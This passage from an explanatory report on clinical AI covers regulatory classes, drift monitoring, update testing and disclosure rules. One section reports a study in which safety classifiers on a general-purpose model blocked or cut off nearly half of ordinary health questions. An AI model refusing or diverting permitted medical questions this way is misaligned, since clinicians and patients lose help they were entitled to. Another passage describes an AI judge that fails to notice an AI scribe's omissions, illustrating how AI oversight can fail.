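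A tool's class is also a poor guide to how much supervision the tool needs from the clinician using it. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, checks photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease without requiring a specialist to interpret them. It is in class II, like the mammography software that only marks areas for a radiologist to examine. Clinicians need to know a tool's permitted use as well as its class, because the permitted use determines whether anyone will check a normal result.

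A change in permitted use can also require different evidence. If an image-reading tool were allowed to clear low-risk mammograms by itself, studies of radiologists working with the tool would no longer be enough, because they don't measure how well it works alone.

### European classes and the AI Act

The European Union has four main classes of medical device: I, IIa, IIb and III. Suppliers can certify most class I devices themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess devices in higher classes. Under the older rules, much decision-support software was in class I. The Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in 2021, puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class is IIb if the software's errors could cause a serious deterioration in health, and III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

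The same program could therefore move from class I to class IIa without being updated. Its supplier would need an independent assessment and might have to collect more evidence. Clinicians might benefit from better instructions or closer monitoring of errors, but they could also lose a useful product if its supplier found certification too expensive. A 2023 amendment gave suppliers of many older products until the end of 2028 to comply with the new rules, so two similar tools in one hospital may have met different requirements.

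The EU's AI Act adds another classification, high-risk, which applies to AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent assessment. Most diagnostic software falls into this category. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI in areas such as data quality, record keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Hospitals will also have to assign suitably trained people to oversee it.

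A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives two new start dates. The first, 2 December 2027, applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The second, 2 August 2028, applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. A hospital could therefore face the duties for a triage system eight months before it faces them for an image reader.

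The postponement doesn't affect the requirements of medical-device law. If a clinician hears in 2027 that a scanner's AI is "high-risk", that doesn't mean the AI already meets the AI Act's requirements, or that someone has recently found it unsafe.

### When a developer decides that a model is too capable

Developers classify general-purpose models in a different way. They test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and may restrict it if it could. These restrictions can also affect health questions, because medicine shares much of its vocabulary with biology and chemistry.

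Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had extra safeguards but the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Separate AI systems checked each request and sent those related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when this happened and reported that it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

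The rate was much higher for health questions. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 questions from a standard test set into Fable 5 during its first four days. The safeguards sent nearly half of them to Opus 4.8.

| Questions | Sent to the weaker model |
|---|---|
| All | 243 of 500 (49%) |
| **By subject** | |
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (89%) |
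| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26%) |
| **By type** | |
| Prognosis or severity | 101 of 160 (63%) |
| Definition | 137 of 276 (50%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment | 1 of 55 (2%) |

Similar questions could have different outcomes. Fable 5 answered whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but the safeguards sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 began answering another 21 questions before a safety interruption cut it off. Adiniaev and colleagues consider these partial answers more worrying because the missing part may contain an important qualification.

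These questions came from the public, so the rate for clinicians could be higher or lower. Clinicians often ask about diagnosis and treatment, which rarely triggered the safeguards in this test, but they also use more technical language, which may trigger them more often. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which included too many about prognosis and too few about definitions. Adjusting for this barely changed the overall rate. The researchers did not record how Opus 4.8 answered, so the study doesn't show that people received worse advice.

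The restriction still makes it harder for a doctor to judge the tool from experience. A doctor who found Fable 5 reliable on back pain might expect the same of its answers about cancer, most of which would have come from another model. The on-screen notice helps if the doctor sees it and knows how the two models differ. A hospital that built its own assistant on Fable 5 would need to make sure its staff also saw the notice.

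Published test scores had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's overall score. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, published one set of scores that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A hospital comparing models could have found several scores for "Fable 5", none of which necessarily reflected the mix of answers its own doctors received.

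Anthropic changed the safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The update reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% across Anthropic's products, and the company expected healthcare professionals to get more help with clinical tasks. If the same reduction had applied to every kind of question in the June test, about 7% of the questions would still have gone to the weaker model.

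By then, the safeguards redirected requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Over the summer, a doctor's questions about cancer might therefore have moved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, or to Opus 5 if they still triggered the safeguards. Anthropic still restricted requests that it thought could aid weapons research, including some in virology and toxicology. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic considered Opus 5 less dangerous in biology and did not redirect biology questions sent to it, so a doctor who used Opus 5 directly would have avoided these switches for such questions.

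Because of the assessment, Anthropic also required all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability to be kept for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company. A hospital whose privacy rules forbade this could not have used these models.

### When a government withdraws a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

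News coverage of the withdrawal documented no harm to patients and no interruption to a clinical service. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration in the cybersecurity and technology industries. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, came closest to reporting a clinical effect when he complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight. His complaint concerned research, and SiliconANGLE (2026), which reports it, names no hospital.

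The order probably did less damage because it came only three days after launch. Few hospitals could have tested Fable 5 and built it into patient care in that time. It could have been much more disruptive after a year of use, particularly since Anthropic offers products that let healthcare providers use Claude for medical purposes.

Other developers may face similar decisions. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reported at the end of June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in August the administration completed an officially voluntary framework for the most capable models but declined to publish it. Hospitals therefore have little basis for predicting which models the government might restrict. A security order may also come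 without the months of notice given for an ordinary retirement.

### Does a class show how accurate a tool is?

Two equally accurate tools can have different legal status, and a tool's status could change if its developer disclosed more about how it works. FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and it supports decisions that aren't urgent. But the developer doesn't adequately explain its inputs, its validation data or the factors behind each recommendation, so the software fails the fourth criterion and counts as a device.

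Permission to sell a tool doesn't guarantee that it works equally well on every machine it is licensed for. ProFound AI's licence covered both the Siemens and the Philips mammography machines in the Swiss programme, but it missed a much larger share of cancers on the Philips images.

A high-risk classification mainly reflects how much harm an error could do. Doctors may misread it as a sign that the tool is unreliable, or as proof of quality because suppliers of high-risk devices usually have to provide more evidence. A restriction on a general-purpose model can even reflect unusual ability. Anthropic restricted Fable 5's answers on biology because the model was so capable in that field, so the restriction is not evidence that its medical answers were poor.

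Research on drugs suggests that official labels can mislead doctors. In a 2016 survey of American physicians, Kesselheim and colleagues found that many misunderstood what evidence the FDA requires to approve a drug or to designate it a "breakthrough therapy". The survey didn't cover software, and doctors may read the labels on AI tools with more care or with less.

A tool's class still helps clinicians know what evidence should exist. For many devices that the FDA has cleared or approved, they can look up a public summary of the patients, equipment and readers involved in testing. For non-device software, they have to get that information from the supplier or independent studies.

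## How fast can a change be detected, and by what monitoring?

A change in how often a tool raises flags can become obvious within days, while a change in how many cancers it misses can take years to confirm, mainly because flags are much more common than cancers. An image-reading tool may flag hundreds of a radiologist's screening examinations each year, but only a few dozen of the women will have cancer.

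### What one radiologist could notice

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening examinations a year, and 8 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. The radiologist's AI tool has a sensitivity of 90%, so it misses about 4 of the 40 cancers each year. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it will miss about 8. Even a radiologist who kept count couldn't be sure the tool had got worse, because an unchanged tool would miss 8 or more in about 4% of years.

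Statisticians usually ask how many cases a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the calculation is:

Cancers needed = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 85

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Finding 85 cancers takes about 10,600 screens, or just over two years of this radiologist's work. The calculation assumes the old sensitivity was exactly 90%. If the radiologist had to estimate it from earlier cases, they would need about 200 cancers from before the change and 200 from after.

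Now suppose the tool's flag rate rises from 11% to 30%, roughly as it did in Scotland after the X-ray machines' software changed. In the next 500 screens, about five weeks' work, the radiologist would expect 55 flags and get 150. The standard deviation, which measures how much the flag count varies by chance, is only 7.

| Change in the tool | Screens needed | Time at 5,000 screens a year |
|---|---|---|
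| Flag rate rises from 11% to 30% | About 30 | 2 working days |
| Flag rate rises from 11% to 13% | About 2,000 | 5 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | About 3,000 | 7 months |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | About 10,600 | Just over 2 years |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% | About 39,500 | 8 years |

The detection times for sensitivity are too short because they leave out the wait for missed cancers to appear. A radiologist will often find a cancer that the tool missed, but if both miss it, nobody may know for another year or two.

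A normal flag rate provides almost no information about missed cancers. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% and nothing else changed, the tool would raise 8 or 9 fewer flags in 10,600 screens. It would normally raise about 1,170, give or take about 32 by chance.

Detection can be faster where the disease is more common. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year will see 85 cases in about a month. But staff have to agree on which patients had sepsis, and treatment may have prevented some cases.

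### Watching the inputs and the flag rate

Even without knowing any outcomes, a hospital can check for changes by comparing the data a tool receives now with the data it received earlier. It might track patients' ages, the brightness of images or the share of missing laboratory results. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of patients used to be under 50 and 45% are now, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. These checks can run every day, and they may point to a cause, such as a new scanner.

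Checks on a tool's inputs can miss a serious problem, because the tool may fail even though its inputs look the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model for predicting mental-health outcomes got worse, but tests on its three most influential inputs detected no change.

A change in inputs can also be harmless. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy did not fall meaningfully when the images it received changed. The study found that tracking the model's confidence in its answers was more informative, since a drop in confidence often came with a drop in accuracy. But tracking confidence can't detect when a model is confidently wrong, as Rainey and colleagues' model was on one X-ray examination.

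The flag rate is easier to track, and it would have revealed the shifts in Scotland and London within days. Counting flags separately for each machine and department keeps the average from hiding a problem with one scanner.

The flag rate can stay steady even when which patients get flagged changes a lot, as happened with interval cancers after Transpara's update. A change in the flag rate can also be appropriate, for instance if a hospital starts admitting sicker patients.

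### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart helps a hospital decide whether a change in the flag rate is larger than chance would explain. The hospital plots the number of flags each month and sets limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the expected number. At a flag rate of 11%, the radiologist with 5,000 screens a year would expect about 46 flags a month, and the upper limit would be about 65.

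A sudden jump to 30% would cross this limit in the first month. A rise to 13% would bring the average to only 54 flags and would take about 20 months, on average, to cross it.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive months. Each month, the hospital takes the number of flags, subtracts the expected number and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero. With an allowance of 4 and an alarm when the total passes 20, a rise to 13% might look like this:

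| Month | Flags | Flags minus 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 57 | +7 | 9 |
| 3 | 49 | −1 | 8 |
| 4 | 58 | +8 | 16 |
| 5 | 53 | +3 | 19 |
| 6 | 54 | +4 | 23 |

No single month comes close to 65 flags, but the chart raises an alarm in the sixth month. With these settings, it would take about six months on average to detect the rise and would give a false alarm roughly once in 20 years. A lower alarm level would detect changes sooner but give more false alarms.

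Medicine has used such methods to monitor clinicians as well as software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions related tests that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered many of them. These charts can also adjust the expected number for how ill each month's patients are, so a hospital doesn't get an alarm just because it admitted sicker people.

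*KAISEN* (2026) applies cumulative sums to differences in a model's sensitivity between groups of patients. These differences can grow while overall accuracy looks stable. *KAISEN* presents this as a first attempt, not a validated method for clinics. Small groups take longer to monitor. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients and has the same rate of disease as the rest, collecting a given number of cases from it takes ten times as long as collecting them from all patients.

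A hospital needs to know how much ordinary variation to expect before it can interpret any of these charts. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across different parts of that period. Someone who looked at only one part could have mistaken this variation for a decline or an improvement in the tool.

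### Checking predictions against outcomes

If a tool gives each patient a percentage risk, a hospital can check whether the percentages match what happens. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should develop the condition. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a cumulative sum chart that raises an alarm when predictions and outcomes stop matching, and tests it on a model that classifies everyday photographs, not on a clinical tool.

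Predictions can match outcomes on average without distinguishing patients who have a disease from those who don't. If 8 in 1,000 women at screening had cancer, a tool that gave every woman a 0.8% risk would pass this check but would not help a radiologist find the cancers. A hospital therefore also needs to track the AUC.

The larger problem is waiting for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) contrasts credit card fraud, where the truth is mostly known within days, with clinical prediction, where it can take years. In the mental-health simulation, the model handled 300 cases a day, and an alarm was meant to go off when the share of correct flags fell by more than 5%. When outcomes were known at once, the alarm went off soon after the model began to fail, but when they took months or years, as they often do in mental health, it never went off before the simulation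 ended.

Successful treatment can also set off a monitoring alarm by making accurate predictions look too high, as in the earlier septic shock example. Adjusting the tool in response could hurt patients. Suppose early treatment has halved a 40% risk of shock. If the supplier adjusted the tool to give such patients a 20% risk, their scores might fall below the threshold for an alert. Doctors would then no longer treat them early, and the rate of shock would return to about 40%. Hospitals therefore need to find out whether care has changed before a tool is adjusted. Breast screening has less of this problem, because treating a cancer doesn't remove the diagnosis from the records.

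### Disagreement between clinicians and the tool

Clinicians' opinions are available long before most outcomes. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends tracking how often clinicians override a tool, along with the number of alerts and how long staff take to act on them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also lists override rates as something to monitor.

A rise in disagreement is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show the cause. The tool may have got worse, the cases may have become harder, or a new group of doctors may be more sceptical. If a tool gets worse and clinicians follow it anyway, as many of the radiologists in Dratsch's study did, disagreement won't rise.

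Hospitals can reduce this problem by having clinicians judge a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. The sample needs to include cases that the tool didn't flag, or it will reveal only false alarms. But if the clinician and the tool make the same mistake, it will still look like agreement.

Some hospitals may use one AI system to check another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* describes a hypothetical AI "judge" that scores the visit notes written by an AI scribe. The scribe might start leaving out follow-up instructions without changing the judge's scores, and only clinicians checking the notes would discover the omissions. The paper proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge, using a cumulative sum chart. It also advises against switching off a judge too quickly after an alarm, because the judge may be blocking unsafe output.

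### Re-running solved cases

A hospital can avoid waiting for outcomes by keeping a set of past cases with known answers and running the tool on them after every change. Because the cases stay the same, any difference in the results must come from the software (or, for a language model, from its randomness).

Moscow's radiology centre did this for Celsus Mammography with the 100 examinations described earlier. One condition for passing was an AUC of at least 0.81, which the testers based on the lower end of the range for radiologists. A new version can meet a fixed pass mark and still be worse than the last. Version 0.18 had a lower AUC than version 0.17, but both passed easily.

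The set was also small, with about 50 abnormal examinations, so a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would mean only five more misses. Even if those five were the only abnormal examinations on which the old and new versions disagreed, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.06). A tester could still look at the five images and find, for example, that they all showed the same kind of tumour.

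A test set of old images can't reveal a problem with new equipment. The images in the Moscow test set came from three manufacturers' machines, while the clinics used machines from ten. A test set collected before the Scottish machines were upgraded would have given the same results afterwards, no matter how many extra women the tool was flagging. The Moscow set is also now public, so developers could adjust their tools to do well on it.

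The centre therefore also monitored the tool in use. Vasilev and colleagues report that the centre checked every month for examinations with no result or an incomplete one, and asked the developer to investigate if either kind of defect exceeded 10%. The average share of defects fell from 9% to 1%. An expert also reviewed a random sample of 20 examinations a month in 2021 and 80 a month in 2022. These samples are large enough to reveal common errors, but at 8 cancers per 1,000 women, 80 examinations would include less than one cancer on average.

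### Shadow running before a switch

Hospitals can also look for problems before a new version affects patients through shadow running, in which the new version analyses current cases but clinicians don't see its output. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found that many sources recommend this before full use. *Before Sepsis Strikes* explains that such a silent phase can test whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would get and how well the tool predicts for current patients.

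Shadow running is good at finding problems that appear quickly. A month of it would be enough to show that a new version flags twice as many women or fails on images from one scanner. It is much worse at measuring missed cancers, because 5,000 shadow readings would include only about 40 cancers.

During shadow running, nobody sees the new version's output, so it can't change the outcomes used to judge it. But if the old version is still sending alerts, those alerts still affect care. Suppose both versions flag a patient. Staff treat the patient in response to the old version's alert and the patient stays well, so the new version's correct warning looks like a false alarm. Shadow running also can't show whether clinicians will follow the new version's advice when it is right.

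Past cases provide larger numbers. A screening programme with 100,000 past examinations would have about 800 cancers, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 2 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the women screened, the margin would be nearly 7 points. The programme could therefore be fairly sure that a new version was no worse overall but still know little about its performance in that group.

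Checking groups separately is still worthwhile. In Siddappa and colleagues' simulation, a hospital that compared only the totals would have approved the update despite its effect on patients without laboratory results.

### Is the new version really better?

Developers often try many changes and keep the one that scores best on a set of test cases. The best score is likely to be partly luck, especially if they tried many. If 20 new versions are all exactly as good as the current one, some will score higher by chance, and the developer may release one of them as an improvement.

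Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a stricter test for accepting an update:

1. Divide the cases with known answers into three parts.
2. Choose the best update using two parts and measure its gain on the third. Repeat this so that each part serves once as the test.
3. Resample the results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance.
4. Accept the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain, near the bottom of this range, is above a minimum set in advance.

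Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with a simpler rule that accepts any update scoring higher than the current model, then tested each accepted update on new cases that had not been used to select it. On 12 prediction tasks built from past clinical data, 20% of the updates accepted under the simpler rule performed the same as the old model or worse, compared with none under BRIDGE. On other datasets, the share was 12.5% to 25.6% under the simpler rule and 0.5% to 1.7% under BRIDGE.

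Small gains were the most likely to be false. When an update scored up to half a percentage point higher than the current model, between 38% and 64% of the apparent improvements were false, compared with between 0% and 4% for gains above 2 points. A hospital therefore has little reason to expect any benefit when a supplier announces a gain of 0.3 points after trying many versions.

The clinical evidence for BRIDGE is limited. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and the reduction was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for this. To block false improvements, the method also has to reject some small but real ones. Because BRIDGE tests the overall gain, an update could pass and still introduce errors in cases where clinicians had learned to trust the tool. A hospital would need to check those cases separately.

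### Did the update make the tool fairer?

Comparing how two versions perform for different groups is even harder. An audit might measure the gap between a tool's sensitivity in men and in women, and check whether the gap is smaller in the new version. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) tested how reliable such audits are on simulated data, where the right answer was known.

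In one test, Ceross and Zhu ran 2,000 audits of models that had been updated repeatedly. Each audit used 1,250 cases from each of ten periods and could find that the average gap had grown, shrunk or changed by less than half a percentage point, or it could be inconclusive. They also analysed the same data with two standard methods for calculating a 95% confidence interval.

| Result of the audit | First method (percentile) | Second method (basic) |
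|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong conclusion | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |

The second method gave nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but about 10% of its conclusions were wrong, compared with 4% for the first. In 13 audits, it wrongly indicated that the gap had shrunk. A hospital or supplier could therefore get a more definite answer from the same evidence by changing the method. Most audits were inconclusive with either method, even with 12,500 cases each.

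Part of the difficulty is that chance makes small gaps look bigger. Suppose the old version detects 50% of sick patients in both groups, and the new one detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the true gap has grown by 5 percentage points. In any sample, the old version will appear to do slightly better in one group or the other, and an audit that ignores which group it is will count this as a gap every time. With 500 sick patients from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, Ceross and Zhu calculate that the audit would find an average increase of only about 3 points. Adding more periods of the same size would make the estimate more precise, but it would still average about 3 points.

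A gap can also shrink because the tool has got worse for the group it used to serve better. Suppliers therefore need to report the results for each group, not just the difference between them.

### Who monitors tools in practice?

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report some monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey, usually completed by a hospital's chief information officer. In 2024, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, including 58% that did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% didn't know, leaving about 3% that reported none.

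These figures probably make monitoring look better than it is. The survey didn't measure how well or how often hospitals monitored their models, so a hospital that checked alert numbers once a year could count the same as one with weekly charts for each ward. The survey also covered models for billing and scheduling, and only about half of hospitals responded.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same survey but reports a lower figure for the same year, with 58.1% of hospitals monitoring their models after introducing them. This matches the share that Chang and colleagues give for hospitals monitoring all or most models, so it probably leaves out hospitals that monitored only a few.

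Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A change in the questionnaire or in who answered it could explain part of such a large increase. But a hospital that doesn't know who developed a model will struggle to find out when the model has changed.

In Chang and colleagues' analysis, 74% of hospitals said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and two-thirds had a dedicated committee or task force. Sharing responsibility brings in more expertise, but it could also lead each group to assume that another is doing the monitoring.

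There is less evidence that practising clinicians stay involved. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool afterwards. Yesil's conclusion that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" goes too far, because a hospital may monitor a tool without describing this in a paper. The summary also doesn't identify the review, so readers can't easily check how the studies were chosen.

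Hospitals that want to improve their monitoring have little research to guide them. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and varied. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for American hospitals that covers monitoring, according to HIT Consultant.

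### Should monitoring be central or local?

The best argument for central monitoring is that it pools far more cases than one radiologist sees. The Moscow clinics sent 423,207 examinations to Celsus in 2022. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, they would have seen 85 cancers about every nine days, while a radiologist working alone would take two years to see that many. Once missed cancers appear, central monitoring collects enough of them to measure a change, but it doesn't make them appear any sooner.

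A supplier or a registry that collects results from many hospitals could do the same elsewhere. It could also keep a large set of solved cases and employ statisticians, which a small hospital may not be able to afford. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias. 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic records, so a few companies could monitor tools in many hospitals.

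But combining results can hide a local problem. Suppose a new machine at one of the 112 Moscow sites raised that site's flag rate from 11% to 30%. If all the sites were the same size, the overall rate would rise to only 11.2%, a change that could easily happen by chance in a month. Staff at the site would see about 95 flags that month instead of 35. A central monitor therefore has to analyse each site separately as well as all of them together.

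Suppliers also have a commercial interest in the results of monitoring and often don't know what happened to the patients. Even honest monitoring can depend on disputed choices, such as how to define sepsis when testing Epic's model. A registry independent of the supplier would have less reason to choose the definition that makes the model look better.

*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) proposes that the supplier provide evidence on the tool's accuracy, its performance in different groups of patients and its handling of unfamiliar data. The hospital would check this evidence every year, and whenever the model or the patient population changed. If results fell well below those at launch, the hospital could require retraining, stop using the tool for a group of patients or suspend it entirely.

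A yearly check would be far too slow to catch a sudden jump in flags, and at most hospitals it would include too few cancers to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity. Kelly also acknowledges that many of the measures have no accepted limits, and suggests treating a statistically significant rise in the tool's prediction errors as a possible breach. A small hospital might then have too few patients to detect a dangerous change, while a very large one might act on a trivial change.

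It makes more sense to give each monitoring task to whoever can do it fastest. Hospitals can count each machine's flags and failed examinations weekly, and have clinicians review some cases without seeing the AI's output. Suppliers or registries can combine data on rarer outcomes across hospitals and compare versions of the AI on large sets of past cases.

Both also need a dated record of what changed. Software engineers keep a "model registry", which *MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) defines as a central store of models and their versions. A hospital's record would also have to include scanner upgrades, new laboratory codes and changes to treatment protocols. In Scotland, researchers could explain the jumps in the flag rate because they knew the date each X-ray machine received its new software.

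## What must clinicians be told about a change, and who is liable?

Device law in the United States and Europe has detailed rules on what a supplier must record, and sometimes submit for approval, when it changes an AI tool. The rules on what the supplier must tell the hospital are looser, and few rules require the hospital to tell the clinicians who use the tool. A radiologist could therefore use a new version of an image-reading tool without knowing it, even if everyone had followed the rules.

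| Who tells whom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier tells regulator | New application for a significant change, unless an authorised plan covers it | Notified body assesses substantial changes |
| Supplier tells hospital | Accurate labelling; the FDA recommends describing each change | Current instructions for use; a safety notice if the change corrects a dangerous fault |
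| Hospital tells clinician | No general federal duty | No general duty in EU device law |
| Hospital reports harm | Must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device | Depends mostly on national law |

### Changes the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, the supplier of a medical device generally needs a new FDA decision before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the supplier can instead describe its intended changes in a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the supplier can make those changes later without another application. The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials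 stressed that these plans are optional and that the agency doesn't review a device again after a change that follows its plan.

In a plan, the supplier lists the changes, explains how it will make and test them, and weighs their risks and benefits. The supplier of a tool that reads mammograms might plan to retrain its model on new images and to accept images from another make of machine. It would set pass marks in advance and compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a version failed, the supplier would have to record the failure and could not release that version. A plan can't change what the device is for, so a supplier couldn't use one to turn a tool that advises radiologists into one that clears mammograms on its own.

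A version that passes could still make new errors in cases where clinicians had learned to trust the old one, so what the supplier tells them matters. The FDA recommends stating in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After a change, the labelling should describe what the supplier did, the data it used and how well the device now performs. The plan should also explain how the supplier will tell users about differences in performance and any known problems it has fixed.

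If a supplier adapts a tool to individual hospitals, the labelling should cover the changes at each site. This would help a doctor in one of Hatherley's examples, who gets different answers from the same diagnostic system at two hospitals because each updates it with local data.

Most of this advice isn't binding, although the law requires accurate labelling with adequate directions for use, and the FDA can make notification a condition of a plan. The agency suggests a version history as one way to inform users, so a supplier could follow the advice by updating a web page, even if no radiologist ever sees it. Changes too small to need an application fall outside the plan. The supplier has to document them in its own files, but the guidance on plans contains no advice to announce them.

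Problem reports are unlikely to make up for missing information about a change. American suppliers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to a device. Doctors can report voluntarily. But someone first has to suspect the tool, and a radiologist who misses a cancer after seeing a low score cannot know that last month's version would have given a high one.

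### American model cards end on 28 December

Another federal rule covers predictive tools, such as sepsis scores, that come with electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme for this software, issued the rule (ONC (2024)). Since January 2025, suppliers of certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they offer. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the supplier will maintain it. This set of information is often called a model card. Suppliers also have to manage the tools' risks.

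Both requirements are about to end. ONC first proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final rule removed only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026), but it still dropped the model cards. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so the cards remain compulsory for a little over three more weeks.

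Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC justified the proposal partly by saying the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful. In the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety.

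ONC is probably right about clinicians, but the commenters are right that this doesn't make the model cards useless. A safety committee needs to know what the supplier promised before it can tell whether the tool has fallen short. The argument that the FDA will oversee safety is weaker, because the FDA narrowed its role in January. A risk calculator that does not have to meet the device requirements under the new policy could now also lose its model card.

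The cards did not alert clinicians to changes, though. A nurse could read on a card how often a supplier planned to update a sepsis score, but would have had to reopen the card after an update and find what had changed. Hatherley cites research showing developers often fail to revise such documents when they update a model.

Hospitals can still ask for the information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 items when they buy a tool and again with every update. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital that depends on one company for its records has much less bargaining power.

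### Europe and the United Kingdom

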